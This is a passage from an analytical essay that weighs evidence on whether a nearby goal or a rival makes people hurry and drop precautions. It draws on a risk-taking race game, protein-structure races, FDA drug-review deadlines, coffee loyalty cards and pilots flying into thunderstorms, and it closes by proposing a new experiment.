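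A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance, depending on their group, of a setback that wiped out their earnings from the game. A winner who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced no risk of a setback.

In the 60 per cent group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27 points each over an average game, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time after the first round. Unsafe was strongly tempting because choosing it once could break a tie and win the whole prize.

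Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting data, so they could not pick the best-looking result afterwards. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict how they played. Neither prediction held. The 90 per cent group chose Unsafe as often as the 60 per cent group. The 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, so a very large difference in risk seems to have had some effect.

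They then looked for patterns they had not predicted, in 2,888 choices by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had. The odds of an Unsafe choice were then nearly twice as high (coefficient 0.640, p = 0.001, odds ratio about 1.9). For someone otherwise equally likely to choose either option, the chance of choosing Unsafe would rise from 50 to about 65 per cent. These estimates apply to players who had just chosen Safe themselves and whose position in the race was average.

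There is less support for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for each step of lead was −0.296, so the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for a player one step behind than for a player who was level. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis controls for each player's first move. Without that control, the coefficient is −0.238 and not significant, and in a simpler analysis it is slightly positive. Part of the difficulty is that choosing Unsafe puts players ahead, so the leaders include many people who are inclined to choose it anyway.

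The response to the rival's last move also shrinks in the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being riskier overall than others. The coefficient falls to 0.282, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and is no longer quite significant (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

The experiment tests the fear of falling behind a rival. It can't test the effect of a near goal, because every pair played by the same rules. After the fifth round, players could always expect four more, so nobody could see the finish approaching. By the standards of Han's model, they were near the finish from the start, since the prize was worth about 11 points per round, compared with ordinary earnings of only 1 or 2.

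The participants were also playing for a few pounds, and a setback hurt only the person who took the risk. People might well be more careful if a failure could harm others, or less careful if winning could make them rich.

### Scientists who fear being scooped

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this field to study how competition affects research quality.

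Structural biologists deposit their finished structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. According to Clancy in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, researchers can see when a team collected its X-ray data and when it submitted its structure, and so how long it worked in between. The database also contains objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein did not have to rely on anyone's opinion.

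The researchers estimated how important each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. The more important structures attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster but less well. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races submitted their structures two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins. Hill remarked that we tend to expect the opposite from competition, reasoning, "This is important, so we'd better get it right."

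Important proteins might be harder to solve well, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among these scientists, importance was less strongly linked to both speed and poor quality. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link should have been just as strong. The study is therefore much better evidence than a simple comparison of contested and uncontested projects, although the two groups of scientists may have differed in other ways.

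In Hill and Stein's model, scientists keep working on a project as long as the improvement is worth more than the added risk that someone else will publish first. Their decision therefore depends heavily on how much they think they would lose if that happened. In a separate study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21 per cent fewer citations.

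Suppose another month of work would make a paper 1 per cent more valuable, and a rival has a 3 per cent chance of publishing in that month (both figures are invented). If being beaten reduces the paper's value by 21 per cent, the expected loss from waiting is about 0.6 per cent, less than the gain, so the team should keep working. If the team believes the reduction would be 60 per cent, it will expect to lose 1.8 per cent by waiting and will publish now.

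Scientists seem to exaggerate the danger of being scooped. iSchools describes a survey in which 877 structural biologists significantly overestimated both how likely it was and how much it would harm them. On average, they put the chance at 27 per cent. Some of the haste in this field may therefore be a response to an exaggerated threat, as when American officials overestimated the Soviet missile force.

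Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures would cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion, counting from the database's founding in 1971. Redoing the work would be expensive, but it can still be done properly. Their results support the claims that competitors hurry and that haste lowers quality, but they don't show that anyone lost the chance to reach the goal.

### Drug reviews that run up to the deadline

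The FDA's drug reviews offer a way to study deadlines without rivalry, because the agency does not compete with another to approve a drug first. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 set deadlines that the agency had to meet for 90 per cent of drug applications.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard and two colleagues found that the deadlines sped up approval and that the agency approved many drugs just before time ran out. Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that this "might lead to unintended consequences with regard to drug safety". He thought safety might improve if the agency had more flexible deadlines and steadily growing resources.

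The rush of approvals just before the deadline shows that a deadline can change when people decide. It is harder to tell whether it makes their decisions worse, because reviewers probably finish the straightforward applications early and spend longest on the doubtful ones. The drugs they approve at the last moment could therefore cause more trouble later even if nobody had hurried. A fair test would compare drugs that looked equally doubtful when the applications arrived.

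A large sample of drugs is still more informative than Gelsinger's trial alone, because it includes drugs that caused no harm. But it leaves open why some decisions came late. The study also concerns a legal deadline, and reviewers get no closer to a transformative discovery as that deadline approaches.

### Speeding up for a free coffee

Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) tested whether people speed up as they approach a goal when they face no rival or danger. They studied a university café's loyalty card, which earned customers a free coffee after ten purchases. On 949 completed cards, the average gap between purchases shrank by 20 per cent, or 0.7 days, from the beginning of the card to the end.

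Customers who started a second card slowed down before speeding up again towards the next free coffee, which a growing habit of buying coffee would not explain. The researchers also gave 42 customers a card that did not lead to a free coffee and paid them a fixed sum for carrying it. Those customers slowed down as their cards filled up, which suggests that the others were not just hurrying before the end of term.

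However, completed cards are a selected sample, as famous expeditions are. When the researchers bought back 73 cards that customers had not finished, they found no steady acceleration, so a near goal may speed up only the people who still want the prize.

Another of their experiments comes closest to isolating perceived nearness. Some customers received a card with ten empty spaces, and others received a card with twelve spaces, two of them already stamped. Both groups had to buy ten coffees, but those whose cards were already stamped took a median of 10 days, compared with 15 for the others, according to Columbia Business School. The difference must have come from how far the customers thought they had to go.

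Kivetz and colleagues think people respond to the proportion of a task that remains. At the start, customers with the longer card had ten twelfths of it (83 per cent) left to fill, while the others had all of theirs. If the same rule applied to careers, a goal ten years away would feel much nearer to someone who had already worked on it for forty years than to someone who had just begun. The study covered only a few weeks of coffee purchases, so it can't establish whether this is so.

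These experiments are good evidence that people hurry when they believe a goal is close. They don't measure what people give up to hurry, because the customers had no precautions to drop.

### Flying into storms near the runway

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, studied flying around thunderstorms, a precaution that does matter. They used radar records of aircraft arriving at Dallas and Fort Worth on nine stormy days in 1997. Their sample avoids the problem of looking only at accidents because it covered nearly 2,000 encounters with storms, whether or not anything went wrong.

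Air traffic controllers generally expect pilots to avoid storms of level 3 or above on a six-level rainfall scale. Pilots flew into such storms in 26 per cent of encounters more than 25 km from the airport (157 of 611) and in 90 per cent of encounters within 25 km (266 of 297).

Pilots may have done this for reasons other than recklessness. Close to the airport, they had less room to turn without losing their place in the landing sequence, and those who did turn away flew much longer routes on average. They were also busier, their radar picked up more clutter near the ground, and they were sometimes too low to judge how strong a storm was. Rhoda and Pawlak did not talk to the pilots, so they couldn't tell which of these reasons mattered.

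Some of these explanations still fit the argument about races, because they suggest that a precaution can require giving up more near the goal. A pilot who would happily add a few minutes to the route 80 km from the airport may be unwilling to give up a landing slot. Other explanations fit less well, because a pilot who can't see how bad a storm is may fly into it without deciding to take a bigger risk.

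Pilots also flew into heavy storms more often when another aircraft had recently flown the same route. They did so in 56 per cent of encounters if one had gone ahead within the previous ten minutes, and in 26 per cent if none had. This looks like the copying in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, but the aircraft in front was not a rival. Its safe passage gave pilots useful information about the storm, though conditions could have changed by the time they arrived.

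Following another aircraft does not fully explain why pilots flew into heavy storms more often near the airport. Among pilots with nobody just ahead of them, 43 per cent of encounters near the airport ended with the aircraft entering the storm, compared with 23 per cent farther out (calculated by subtracting the encounters near the airport from the total for these pilots). Rhoda and Pawlak also found no significant differences between airlines, so a few careless companies probably don't explain the results.

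The study also reports that aircraft running more than 15 minutes late flew into heavy storms in 51 per cent of encounters, compared with 15 per cent for the rest. But the published counts can't be right, because they imply that pilots flew into 305 storms in the other 300 encounters. Late pilots may well have taken more risks, but the size of the difference is doubtful.

### Which steps the studies support

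The argument's second step is that people hurry when they believe the goal is close, and its third is that haste removes precautions.

| Study | What was near | What happened | Step it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | A rival | More unsafe choices after the rival's unsafe choice, and perhaps when behind | Third, but for rivalry |
| Hill and Stein | Rivals | Faster work of lower quality | Second and third, but for rivalry |
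| Carpenter and colleagues | A deadline | Faster reviews and many last-minute approvals | Second, but for a deadline |
| Kivetz and colleagues | The goal, or the appearance of it | Faster purchases | Second |
| Rhoda and Pawlak | The destination | Fewer detours round heavy storms | Third, if the cost of a detour was the reason |

Only the studies of coffee cards and aircraft measure nearness to a goal, and neither involves a race. The studies together support the whole argument only if we assume that the people who speed up near a goal are also the ones who drop precautions, and that a rival would make them more likely to do so. Both assumptions are plausible, but people who know that a mistake could kill them may respond to a near goal differently from people who want a free coffee.

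None of the five studies tests the fourth step, that people fail to reach the goal because precautions were missing. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the probability of a setback themselves, so their results can't show how dangerous real shortcuts are. Rhoda and Pawlak counted flights into storms but not the damage that followed. Testing this step would require a large sample of projects that skipped a precaution, including those where nothing went wrong, and a record of how many could try again after a failure.

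Testing how nearness affects a race would be much easier. Fernández Domingos and Han could give their game a fixed finishing line and borrow the idea of the stamped card. Some pairs would start at the beginning of a ten-step track and others two steps along a twelve-step track, so every player would have ten steps to go, with the same prize and the same risk. If the pairs with the apparent head start chose Unsafe more often, the most likely reason would be that the goal seemed nearer.
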